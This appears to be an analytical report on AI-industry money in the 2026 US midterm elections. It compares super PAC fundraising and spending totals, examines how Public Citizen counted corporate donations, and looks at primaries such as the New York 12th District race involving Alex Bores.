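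Three days after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that the $100 million "never materialized". Campaign ads or a gift to a super PAC would have shown up in FEC filings, so the lack of any record is good evidence that Innovation Council stayed out of the federal races. It did spend on other things, including a policy event it sponsored with the conservative outlet Breitbart News in August and lobbying, for which its director of government affairs registered in late October.

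Hashim also found closer ties to Trump's advisers than the group had made public. The group's Utah filing lists three directors. Two are senior executives of Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks founded, and the third appears to be a consultant who manages Vice President JD Vance's donor relations. Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, had endorsed the group at its launch. Craft Ventures said it was not a donor to the group or involved with it, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

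Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, planned to set up an employee-funded committee called NVPAC, according to a source familiar with the plans cited in Rozen's *Nvidia to start employee-funded US political action committee* (27 August 2026). Unlike a super PAC, this more traditional kind of committee may give directly to candidates, but it can raise and give only limited amounts. Meta and Google already had one, and Anthropic registered its own, AnthroPAC, in April. Employees may each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). NVPAC would therefore need 200 employees giving the maximum to raise $1 million, and it had only about two months before the election.

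Companies like Nvidia can also reach lawmakers through lobbying. In 2025, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent a total of $50.9 million lobbying Congress, according to a count by the campaign-finance group Issue One cited by WYSU.

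## How much AI money was in the midterms?

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. Stan reported the count two days after the vote, and it covers both sides of the industry's dispute over regulation. Other totals in the press ran as high as $265 million, and some journalists described promises and donations as money already spent.

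The same political dollar can be counted in several totals as it moves from donor to ad. A donor's commitment appears in no filing until the donor pays. The payment then becomes part of a committee's receipts, and the committee may pass it to an affiliate, which eventually buys an ad. White's *Tech Influence Watch* gives separate figures for these stages and warns readers not to add them up. As of September, the crypto and AI industries together had contributed $444.8 million, their committees had funds of $351.4 million, and those committees had spent $131.3 million on federal elections.

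### What the super PACs spent

Counts of spending rest on FEC filings, and they agree well if one allows for their dates and the groups they cover.

The two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, had spent nearly $24 million by late May, according to a New York Times report quoted by Goddard (2026) in *Powerful AI Super PACs Are Dueling Over the Midterms*. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, then counted $43.3 million for all AI-focused super PACs: $23.5 million for Leading the Future, $16.6 million for the Public First network and $3.2 million for the rest. That remainder is almost exactly what Chris Larsen's group, You Can Push Back, spent on Alex Bores. WYSU reports the total in a story updated on 14 July, but the count probably dates from 22 June or earlier, because Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), dated 22 June, gives the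 same subtotal for Leading the Future. By the end of June the two networks had spent at least $44 million, excluding Larsen's group, according to CNBC.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put their spending on all the primaries at $50.7 million. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the same analysis, by 26 October Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on general-election races and Public First another $1.1 million, which brings the total to $59.2 million. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, using filings up to 11 November, counted $62.8 million, of which $36.0 million came from groups that wanted lighter regulation and $26.8 million from groups that wanted stronger rules.

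White's $79 million is about $16 million higher, probably because it covers more groups. AI and tech groups outside the two networks spent roughly $6 million in the New York primary alone, according to WYSU's figures. Business Insider's total was $65 million by 26 July. If that total measures candidate spending, it must also include other groups, because the two networks had still spent less than $65 million after the election.

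All these counts exclude spending on races for state office, where Meta concentrated its money, and on issue ads, such as those in Build American AI's $50 million data center campaign. They also exclude Greg Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc.

### What donors gave or promised

In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported. The super PAC itself had received about $75 million by the end of March, some $65 million less than the announced total. Part of the difference probably went to Build American AI and state committees.

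Another part of the $140 million had probably been pledged but not yet received. The network had claimed $125 million for 2025, so its announced total rose by only about $15 million in a quarter when the super PAC alone took in $25 million. The simplest explanation is that the $125 million already included gifts that had not arrived. If the Brockmans' second $25 million was among them, the network never had the full $140 million.

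CNBC's figure of more than $200 million for the two networks also relies on what the groups said they had raised. Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in 2025, and Public First claimed $80 million by the end of June, for a total of $205 million. Citing CNBC's story, The Next Web (2026) reported spending that "runs into the hundreds of millions", but CNBC had put the spending at $44 million, about a fifth of the money raised.

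The Washington Post's $185 million is harder to interpret. Barrientos's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* uses the same figure for what AI firms were putting into the elections to shape their own regulation. The figure dates from June, when the two networks had spent less than a quarter of that amount on federal candidates, so it must include donations, commitments or money for other purposes, but it is unclear which.

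The Campaign Legal Center's figure of over $180 million, published on 29 September, counts what AI developers, executives and investors had given to the industry's super PACs and dark-money groups, on both the OpenAI and Anthropic sides. Because it counts donations and includes nonprofits, it can be far higher than the super PACs' spending on candidates without contradicting that figure. It can also overstate the money available for campaigning, because Anthropic barred the use of its $40 million in elections.

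### The $265 million in September's coverage

Some coverage in September put the industry's money at $265 million. Three previously reported sums add up to exactly that amount: $100 million for Leading the Future at its launch, $100 million for Innovation Council Action and $65 million from Meta. No known source confirms that the figure came from adding these sums.

The match is weak evidence because so many round numbers were in circulation. The Washington Post's $185 million and Public First's $80 million also add up to $265 million. Similarly, $75 million from Leading the Future's four main donors, $40 million from Anthropic and $65 million from Meta add up to the Campaign Legal Center's $180 million, but that does not show how the center calculated its total.

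If the $265 million did come from those three sums, it was a poor measure of the money in the elections. Innovation Council Action's share never materialised, Meta's was for state races, and the figure would leave out the Public First network.

| Figure | Source | Cut-off date | Groups included | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $140 million | Leading the Future, via Axios | April 2026 | Leading the Future and its affiliates | Money the group said it had raised, probably including commitments |
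| $75.1 million | White | End of March; unchanged in November | The super PAC Leading the Future only | Receipts |
| Over $200 million | CNBC | End of 2025 for Leading the Future, end of June 2026 for Public First | The two main networks | The groups' own fundraising totals |
| $185 million | Washington Post | June 2026 | Unclear | Unclear, but more than candidate spending |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Published 29 September 2026 | Super PACs and dark-money groups on both sides | Gifts from companies, executives and investors |
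| $265 million | Press coverage | September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear; possibly a sum of announced totals |
| $43.3 million | OpenSecrets, via WYSU | Late June 2026 | AI-focused super PACs | Spending on congressional races |
| $44 million | CNBC | End of June 2026 | The two main networks | Spending on congressional races |
| $65 million | Business Insider | 26 July 2026 | Probably more than the two networks | Probably spending |
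| $62.8 million | PaidForPolitics | 11 November 2026 | The two networks, without one late super PAC | Spending on federal candidates |
| $79 million | Tech Influence Watch, via Stan | Election, November 2026 | AI super PACs on both sides | Spending on 68 House and Senate seats |

### Following Leading the Future's money

The super PAC Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments and had raised about half that by the end of 2025. It and its affiliates entered 2026 with $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave another $25 million in February, bringing the super PAC's receipts to $75.1 million, according to White's page on the network. As of late November, the page listed no large gifts after February, so the super PAC seems to have relied for most of the campaign on money it had raised by then.

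The same page gives a higher "combined" total of $80.8 million, made up of the parent's $75.1 million, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission. But that total appears to count $5 million twice, because the parent sent that amount to Think Big in December 2025. Without the double count, outside donors gave the network's super PACs about $75.8 million. Think Big's other $500,000 matches the investor Ron Conway's October 2025 gift, which would explain why Conway, whom the super PAC named as a main donor, hardly shows up in the parent's receipts.

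The parent then moved $43 million to its affiliates by the end of June, including $3 million for a state committee in Florida. PaidForPolitics puts the side's transfers to other committees at $47.0 million, so about $4 million more probably followed in the autumn. It excludes these transfers from its spending total because the affiliates report the same money again when they buy ads.

White's page shows $37.3 million of candidate spending in 50 races. That is about half of what outside donors gave the super PACs, and little more than a quarter of the $140 million the network announced. Think Big spent $18.5 million, American Mission spent $16.3 million, and a new super PAC called Building the Future spent $2.5 million. The network formed Building the Future to support candidates who favoured data centers, and the committee began running ads only in mid-October. Of the total, $18.8 million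 supported Republicans, $10.3 million supported Democrats, and $8.2 million paid for the campaign against Bores.

One late committee can greatly change the total for a race. PaidForPolitics shows $2.3 million of support for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but leaves out the committee Building the Future. White includes it and shows $5.2 million.

It is less certain how much money Leading the Future had left. Stan cites a WIRED report that it ended the cycle with just over $20 million. Bot Mutiny, summarising Sledge's analysis, says the whole network had $34 million according to its latest report before 29 October. White's page gives Leading the Future's remaining cash as $0, which can't be right if the other reports are.

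Subtracting the candidate spending and the $3 million for Florida from the lower figure still leaves about $15 million unaccounted for. Some of it probably paid for consulting and other costs that the committees did not report as support for a candidate. By late October, the two arms had paid their main contractors $38.7 million, about $4 million more than White's count of their candidate spending for the entire campaign. The $20 million may also have been the parent's balance alone, with the arms holding cash of their own.

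### Compared with crypto and the parties

Fairshake, the crypto network, had $193 million at the beginning of 2026, nearly four times as much as Leading the Future and its affiliates, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Fairshake went on to spend $154.5 million, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. That was about four times what Leading the Future spent on candidates and almost twice what all the AI super PACs spent on them. Fairshake also spent money in Ohio again, where the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, according to White. That was about as much as both AI networks spent on all their candidates.

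A fairer comparison may be with crypto's 2024 campaign, which AI investors set out to imitate. White's *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* puts the crypto industry's spending that year at $130 million. CNBC says Fairshake "dropped" $200 million into those races, but that is probably closer to what it raised, given Bloomberg's count of $140 million shortly before the election. On White's figures, the AI groups' $79 million was a little over 60 percent of crypto's total, and they spent much of it against each other.

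Crypto's totals for 2026 also differ between money set aside and money spent. White found in the spring that the industry had moved at least $288 million toward the midterms, but its super PACs ended up spending $170 million.

Some of the largest reported figures combine AI and crypto money. The Nation (2026) reported in May that crypto and AI super PACs had amassed more than $321 million. Duong (2026), in *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections*, counted at least $100 million in spending by the two industries' committees up to 28 July. By the election, White's combined figure was $250 million, and AI groups accounted for less than a third of it. The $517 million in Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* covers corporations of every kind.

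The parties' own super PACs are much larger than the AI industry's. Senate Majority PAC, the main super PAC for Senate Democrats, raised $151 million between July and September, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Super PAC for Senate Dems Raises Record $151 Million* (2026). That is nearly double what all the AI super PACs together spent over the whole cycle.

A complete total for the midterms won't be available until committees file their post-election reports. For comparison, $79 million is about 3 percent of the $2.72 billion in independent expenditures that super PACs reported for the 2024 elections, though presidential years draw more money than midterms. The AI groups could still dominate an individual race. By PaidForPolitics' figures, the two networks spent $23.2 million for and against Bores, more than a third of their spending on federal candidates.

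## What does Public Citizen's $517 million figure measure?

Public Citizen's $517 million figure counts money from companies in every industry, and AI and Big Tech companies together supplied only about 12 percent of it. Rick Claypool, a research director at the group, published the figure on 30 June 2026 in a study. Reuters' *The New Kingmakers* (2026), a story about crypto, AI and betting money, used it in August. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reprinted that story on 4 September, a week after Public Citizen replaced the figure with a higher one.

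### What the study counted

Claypool added up contributions of $5,000 or more from for-profit corporations to super PACs and hybrid PACs. A hybrid PAC keeps two accounts, one for limited gifts to candidates and one that works like a super PAC's. For the 2026 elections he used FEC filings covering January 2025 to March 2026, and for earlier elections he used data from OpenSecrets.

By this measure, corporations had already given more by March 2026 than in any earlier two-year election cycle. They gave $461 million in the 2024 cycle and $184 million in the 2022 cycle, which also ended in midterms. Claypool puts the total since the 2010 *Citizens United* ruling at $1.58 billion, so nearly a third of it came in the 15 months to March 2026. His comparison with 2024 understates the growth, because the 2024 figure includes the final months before a presidential election, while the 2026 figure stops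 seven months before the vote.

However, corporate giving was already surging when AI companies joined in. The steepest rise came between the 2022 and 2024 cycles, when giving grew two and a half times and crypto companies contributed more than $170 million.

Claypool counted donations to committees, though he calls the money corporate "spending", and a committee may hold a donation for months. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, still had about $130 million left in August, according to Reuters. The $517 million therefore can't be compared with the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on candidates.

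Reuters wrote that companies had spent the $517 million on House and Senate races, but nearly a quarter of it ($120.6 million) went to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. At least one of those gifts arrived days before his inauguration in January 2025. Win for America, the betting companies' super PAC, reportedly planned to focus on state legislative races and to give money to committees working on them.

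Unlike many other totals, Claypool's avoids counting a gift twice when one super PAC passes it to another, because he counted each gift when it left the company.

### How much of it came from AI?

Claypool singled out three sectors, which together gave $294 million, or 57 percent of the total.

| Sector | Given by March 2026 | Share of $517 million | Of which, to the sector's own super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
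| Crypto | $189 million | 37% | $82 million to Fairshake |
| Big Tech and AI | $60 million | 12% | $50 million to Leading the Future |
| Online betting | $46 million | 9% | $43 million to Win for America |
| All other industries | About $223 million | 43% | Not applicable |

Nearly all of the corporate money that Claypool found for Leading the Future came from Andreessen Horowitz, and the other $100,000 came from Perplexity. Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million made up more than four fifths of the Big Tech and AI total. The rest of that total, about $10 million, was 2 percent of all the corporate money in the study.

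Much of that $10 million had no obvious connection with AI policy. About $6 million went to MAGA Inc. from two donors on Claypool's list. Tools for Humanity, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's eye-scanning company, gave $5 million, and the chipmaker AMD gave $1 million.

AI money was therefore a fairly small part of the corporate surge, and it depended on a single donor. Crypto companies gave three times as much, from several large donors. Even the older industries gave more to MAGA Inc. than most of the AI sector gave to anyone. The pipeline company Energy Transfer alone gave MAGA Inc. $12.5 million.

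### The August update

Public Citizen raised its count to $646 million on 27 August, in *Corporate Money in the 2026 Midterms Surges to $650 Million*. That total was 40 percent more than in the whole 2024 cycle and included $129 million of new corporate money from filings for April to June.

AI groups did not drive the increase. Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) lists the largest recipients of the new money as Win for America, MAGA Inc. and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group associated with the billionaire Koch brothers. Reuters, citing Public Citizen's estimates, put the betting companies' gifts at more than $72 million by August. That is about $26 million more than Claypool counted up to March, so betting may account for a fifth of the increase.

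Leading the Future took in little new money that spring. If other AI and Big Tech companies gave nothing more, the sector's share would have fallen from 12 percent to about 9 percent. They probably gave something, so the share was likely a bit higher than that.

### Did the firm give the $50 million, or did its founders?

Claypool credits the $50 million to the firm Andreessen Horowitz. Bloomberg Government credits the firm's two founders, and NOTUS reported that each "personally gave" $12.5 million in 2025. Transformer also classes the gifts as individual donations rather than company money. This matters because a study of corporate money should leave out gifts from individuals.

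The super PAC's filing largely settles the matter for the first half of the money. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August to December 2025, lists a $25 million contribution from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, on 22 August, with the note "see attribution below". ("A16z" is the firm's nickname.) Further down, it lists $12.5 million each for Horowitz and Andreessen, with the same date and the label "partnership attribution".

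These three entries describe one payment of $25 million. The super PAC reported $50.1 million in contributions for the period, which is the sum of the firm's $25 million, the Brockmans' $25 million and Perplexity's $100,000. If the founders had also given separately, the total would have been $25 million higher.

Federal rules require the double listing when a limited liability company (LLC) is taxed as a partnership rather than a corporation. According to the FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions*, the LLC's gift also counts as a gift from its partners, and the LLC must tell the committee how to divide it between them. In an example from the FEC's *Partnership contributions*, Abigail Adams and Dolley Madison each own half of a "First Ladies Partnership" that donates $2,000, so the committee also lists $1,000 under each of their names.

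A partnership can attribute a gift to only some of its partners, as Andreessen Horowitz did, but it must then deduct the money from those partners' profits alone. So although the firm made the payment, its two founders bore the whole cost if the firm followed the rule.

The second $25 million seems to have taken the same route. Leading the Future (2026) reported exactly $25 million in contributions for January to March, and Axios attributed all of it to the firm and its founders. White's page on the network shows the same pair of $12.5 million entries, dated 11 February.

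Both descriptions are therefore defensible, although "personally gave" is misleading about how the money was routed. Claypool seems to have classified donations by the name on the payment. His list of corporate donors to MAGA Inc. even includes an LLC that he labels as an individual or family "spending vehicle". The FEC does not count an LLC taxed as a partnership as a corporation, so a strict count of corporate money would exclude the $50 million.

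Claypool was also inconsistent about the firm's money. His table shows it giving $50 million to Leading the Future and $1.65 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for House Republicans, but nothing to Fairshake. He concluded that the firm had "apparently shifted priorities" from crypto to AI. But *FairShake*, a page of Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed, shows that each founder gave Fairshake $11.9 million on 10 December 2025. Smaller gifts to Fairshake's affiliates bring the total to about $24 million. Reuters counts at least $23.8 million of this as the firm's money.

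The missing gift can't be counted elsewhere in Claypool's crypto total. He found $82.6 million of corporate money for Fairshake, and Coinbase and Ripple gave $81.5 million of that, so the remaining $1.1 million is too small to include the gift. The firm was still a major crypto donor, though it gave about twice as much to the AI super PAC.

The treatment of these gifts changes AI's share a great deal:

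| How to treat the Andreessen Horowitz gifts | Big Tech and AI | All corporate money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Claypool did | $60 million | $517 million | 12% |
| Credit the firm with both the AI and the crypto gifts | $60 million | $541 million | 11% |
| Credit the founders with both | $10 million | $467 million | 2% |

The choice has much less effect on Claypool's main finding, that corporate giving set a record, because the same question applies to the 2024 cycle. Chapman and Allison (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump*, reported that by July of that year the firm had given Fairshake $44 million under the name AH Capital Management, and that the filings attributed half to each founder. Assuming that the 2024 total includes that $44 million, removing the founders' money from both cycles leaves about $467 million for 2026 and $417 million for 2024. The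 rise is 12 percent with or without their money.

Claypool left the Brockmans' gifts to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc. out of his corporate total because the couple gave as individuals. A reader would have to add those gifts to measure the money from people with a stake in AI, and might have to subtract the founders' gifts to measure company money alone.

### What the count leaves out

Claypool warns that his total is probably too low. It counts only gifts disclosed in FEC filings, and companies can give in at least two ways that do not appear there.

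The first is to give at the state level. Meta's $65 million for state super PACs is larger than the $60 million the study reports for all of Big Tech and AI in federal politics. Adding it would raise the sector's share to about 21 percent, but the comparison would be unfair without other industries' state money, which Claypool did not count.

A company can also give to a dark-money group, which may then fund a super PAC under the group's own name. In June 2026, the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, received $24.29 million from its affiliated nonprofit, One Nation, according to Issue One's *Top Super PACs Raise Nearly $200 Million* (2026). Some of that money may have come from companies, but Claypool could not have counted it in his update because the filing lists the nonprofit as the donor. Business associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include Meta,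 Microsoft and IBM, can also keep their funders private.

Anthropic's gifts to the nonprofit Public First Action are missing for a similar reason. Claypool knew of a $20 million pledge when he published his study, and he described it as support for a group that backs lawmakers who favour regulation. Anthropic barred the use of this money in elections, so it arguably does not belong in a total of election money.

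These gaps make the $517 million a minimum for corporate political giving. Their effect on AI's share is much less clear, because nobody outside the groups knows how the hidden money is divided among industries.

### "Corporate supremacist" and the free-speech defence

Claypool's title calls Fairshake, Leading the Future and Win for America "corporate supremacist" super PACs. He means that they put their business backers' interests ahead of any party or candidate, and that they are willing to support or attack candidates of either party, including in primaries.

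The factual part of this description fits. Leading the Future's website speaks of finding and supporting "pro-AI candidates", and a spokesperson for Win for America said its backers wanted candidates who would keep sports betting legal. But environmental groups and gun-rights groups also judge candidates on one issue, and few people would call them supremacist. Claypool objects that these donors profit from the issue, and "supremacist" expresses his judgment of that. The word also evokes racial supremacism, a connotation that isn't needed to describe the evidence. The description also applies to less of the money than the study's title suggests. The three super PACs received $175 million from their own sectors, about a third of the $517 million. Much of the rest went to committees tied to a party or to Trump.

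Supporters told Reuters that the spending gives new industries a voice that older corporate interests have long had. Banks, drug makers and oil companies built their influence over decades, and a young industry facing its first major laws has an obvious reason to take part. The legal defence of the spending is broader, because *Citizens United* also protects independent political speech by unions and nonprofits, including those that campaign against corporate money.

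Claypool answers that the loudest speakers crowd out everyone else. When corporations spend heavily on politics, he told Reuters, "there's less room for talk about what people really care about". He said Congress, for example, was spending an inordinate amount of time on crypto rules while people wanted cheaper groceries. He supports a bill to abolish super PACs, another to require more disclosure, and a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*. Of the three, only the disclosure bill fits easily with that ruling, which upheld disclosure requirements.

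Fairshake's ads typically do not mention cryptocurrency, according to Citation Needed. This weakens the claim that the money gives the industry a voice in public debate, because voters who see the ads don't hear its case. It also weakens the claim that the money crowds other subjects out of the campaign, because the ads are about those subjects. If Claypool is right about the effect, it probably works through politicians, who know which industry paid for the ads and may give its bills more time. The constitutional defence does not depend on any of this, because the First Amendment protects an independent ad whether or not it mentions the sponsor's business.

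## Which primaries did the money go into, and what did it achieve there?

Leading the Future and the Public First network spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries in 2026. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that went into the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where the two networks took opposite sides on Alex Bores. They divided the other $29.4 million among dozens of candidates, most of whom won.

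### Why primaries in safe seats?

In a safe seat, the winner of the dominant party's primary will almost certainly go to Congress. Fewer people vote in a primary than in November, so an advertiser has fewer voters to persuade. According to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026), the parties' main super PACs rarely spend large sums in primaries and concentrate on contested districts in the general election. Half a million dollars can therefore make an outside group one of the biggest advertisers in a primary, though it would be a very small share of the spending in a close general election race.

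Open seats, where no incumbent is running, are particularly attractive places to spend. Texas had many of them in 2026 because of retirements and new district lines. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, concentrated on these races and helped three AI-friendly candidates win crowded primaries in March, according to The Texas Tribune.

State races can be cheaper still. Birnbaum and Allison (2026) reported in *AI is already reshaping U.S. politics at every level* that Meta's PAC spent $174,000 supporting David Cook, a candidate for the Texas Senate. One of his opponents, Rena Schroeder, opened her campaign by calling for an end to data center construction. She believes Meta's money made it impossible for her to win.

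The networks looked for candidates who had already shown some sympathy with their aims. American Mission spent about $511,000 to help Jessica Steinmann, a Texas Republican whose website called for less regulation of AI so that the country could stay ahead of China. It also spent about $130,000 on Jace Yarbrough, another Texas Republican, who published an op-ed in February in favour of investing in American AI. The candidates may have taken these positions to attract the money or because they believed in them.

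Groups sometimes backed candidates who did not fully share their positions. Public First's Republican arm spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer in Houston, although she wanted to help write President Trump's AI framework into law and Public First opposed the framework's preemption of state laws.

Both networks also helped sitting members of Congress. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres of the Bronx across his primary and the general election, and about $290,000 supporting Yvette Clarke of Brooklyn, according to Citation Needed. Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had spent roughly $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee of North Carolina by the end of March, Axios reported.

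### What 25 wins out of 28 means

CNBC found that by early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. Two were still waiting for their elections, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

These records show little about what the money achieved. If each of the 26 Leading the Future candidates with a result had a 95 percent chance of winning without help, an average of 24.7 would win, so 25 victories is about what we would expect if the money made no difference. Nobody knows the real chances, and some were surely lower, especially in crowded open primaries. But Adam Kovacevich, founder of the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, said that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always beat challengers. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg,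 2026) quotes him as saying it is too early to judge either side's strategy a success.

American Mission backed Tom Sell in west Texas only after he had taken 40 percent of the vote in the first round, more than double the share of any rival. It spent about $579,000 on him in the opening weeks of the runoff. CNBC's count of a single loss implies that he won. His apparent win is a weak test of what the money achieved, and Yarbrough's victory is an even weaker one because the second-place candidate withdrew before their runoff.

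The records also count every race equally, regardless of how much was spent on it. Public First won 10 of its 11 races, but at least two thirds of the roughly $20 million it had spent by the end of June went into the race it lost.

Backing a likely winner can still make sense for a donor who wants influence. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group, told The Texas Tribune that candidates notice who spends on their behalf. Politicians who received nothing may also listen to the industry because they fear it will spend against them in a later race. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, saw a more modest strategy, "to elect kindred spirits". He said new members may have little say over which policies Congress adopts.

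### New York's 12th District

The district covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and is among the most Democratic in the country. Jerry Nadler was retiring from the seat, so the winner of the 23 June primary would in practice be his successor. Bores, a state assemblyman and former engineer at the data company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025.

Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state AI safety law that Governor Kathy Hochul had softened before signing. According to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, the act requires major AI companies to report safety incidents and their safeguards against catastrophic risks, meaning those that could injure more than 50 people. A spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy PAC told The New Republic, in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*,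 that the other side wanted to end his political career in retaliation for the act. Leading the Future said Anthropic, its investors and groups it funded were spending millions to send Bores to Congress, Brown and colleagues reported.

Think Big attacked first. It had spent $1.1 million against Bores by 19 February, when Public First responded with an initial $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The two sides were fairly close in early June, when Transformer's tracker showed $4.2 million against Bores and $5.5 million for him, but his supporters then widened their lead in spending. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported a total of $3.9 million for Bores in its 10 June filing, the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Birnbaum and Allison's final figure for the same committee is more than $15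 million, so it bought most of its ads in the last two weeks.

#### What the ads were about

One of Think Big's early ads did address AI policy, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation, WYSU reported.

Another ad attacked Bores for his old job at Palantir, which worked for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency whose operations had angered many New Yorkers. Wright, writing for CNN, quoted the narrator as saying, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Palantir was co-founded by Joe Lonsdale, though, who is himself a reported donor to Leading the Future. Bores has said that he left the company over its immigration enforcement work, and his campaign told City & State (2026) that his work there had nothing to do with the ICE contract.

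Later, both sides made the money itself an issue. During one break in a televised debate, three of the five commercials were about Bores, Fortune (2026) reported. Think Big's ad called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. In the next, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC that "Trump's megadonors" had funded to destroy Bores. The third presented him as a champion of the working class.

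Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, talked about AI more directly. In its ads for Bores, it blamed the technology for noisy data centers that drain the water supply and for the loss of millions of jobs. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts supporting Bores, and evidence linking them to Larsen's group, which declined to comment.

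#### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for the race run from $21.3 million to more than $29 million, mostly because reporters counted different groups.

| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | Total | Groups included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | Not given separately | Not given separately | $21.3m | The two networks |
| Birnbaum and Allison | Over $8m | Over $15m | Over $23m | The two networks |
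| Nguyen | $8.15m | $19.4m | $27.8m | The two networks and other tech-funded super PACs |
| WYSU | Not given separately | Not given separately | Over $29m | AI and tech groups |

Larsen's group spent $3.3 million, which explains part of the gap between the $15 million and Nguyen's $19.4 million. Most of the rest probably came from Dream NYC, the super PAC that AI company staff helped fund.

The first two rows are harder to reconcile because they cover the same groups. The counts that list the two sides separately each put Think Big's spending at about $8.1 million. Subtracting that from Sledge's total leaves about $13.2 million for Public First, some $2 million less than Birnbaum and Allison found.

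The gap may be due to ads that Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported but not yet paid for. The committee had about $1 million at the end of March and, according to Axios' figures, received roughly $13 million from its affiliates over the next three months. With the $470,000 it had already spent on Bores, that comes to about $14.5 million, and it had other candidates to support, so it could hardly have paid for $15 million of ads for him by the end of June. But a committee has to report an ad soon after it airs, even if the bill is still unpaid. The higher figure probably includes such ads, and Sledge may have left some of them out. PaidForPolitics, which used filings up to November, also arrived at about $23 million for the two networks, so the higher figure is probably closer to the value of the ads voters saw.

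On either count, Bores had far more AI money for him than against him.

#### Lasher's win

Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 11 percent.

Lasher had the support of Nadler and Hochul, and $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, which was more than Think Big spent against Bores. He would have been a strong candidate without OpenAI or Anthropic, though much of the coverage treated the race as a contest between the two companies. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from them.

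Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on building data centers. Leading the Future therefore removed its chosen opponent without gaining a friendlier vote. A week earlier, Brad Carson, who runs Public First, had said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and "We win either way." That was partly an attempt to lower expectations, since his network went on to spend millions more on Bores. Kovacevich thought both sides had fallen short, because Public First had wanted to show it could elect a prominent champion of regulation.

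Bores's allies argued that the attacks had helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and came within a few thousand votes of winning the seat. Bores might have risen anyway as voters began to pay attention, but the attacks clearly brought him money. Larsen said that his decision to spend "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates. Public First used the attacks in its ads as proof that Bores would stand up to corporate power. Bores would probably have had much less help without Think Big's campaign.

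Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate the result. When asked about it, co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

The best argument for the spending is that it may have frightened other politicians. Molly White, an independent researcher, told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law and that the super PACs' real audience was other candidates. The industry left Lasher alone even though he had supported the same bill, so the warning seems to have been meant for legislators who write such bills and lead the campaign for them.

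It is much less clear that the warning worked. Robert Peters, an Illinois state senator who ran for Congress against Jackson, said that the money had a "chilling effect" on state and local politicians. But in May he and 51 other state senators voted for a bill requiring outside audits of AI developers. The vote shows only that the threat did not stop everyone, since politicians who quietly dropped a bill would be hard to find.

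### Chris Gober and Jesse Jackson Jr.

Two other primaries show why wins and losses are such poor evidence of what the money can do.

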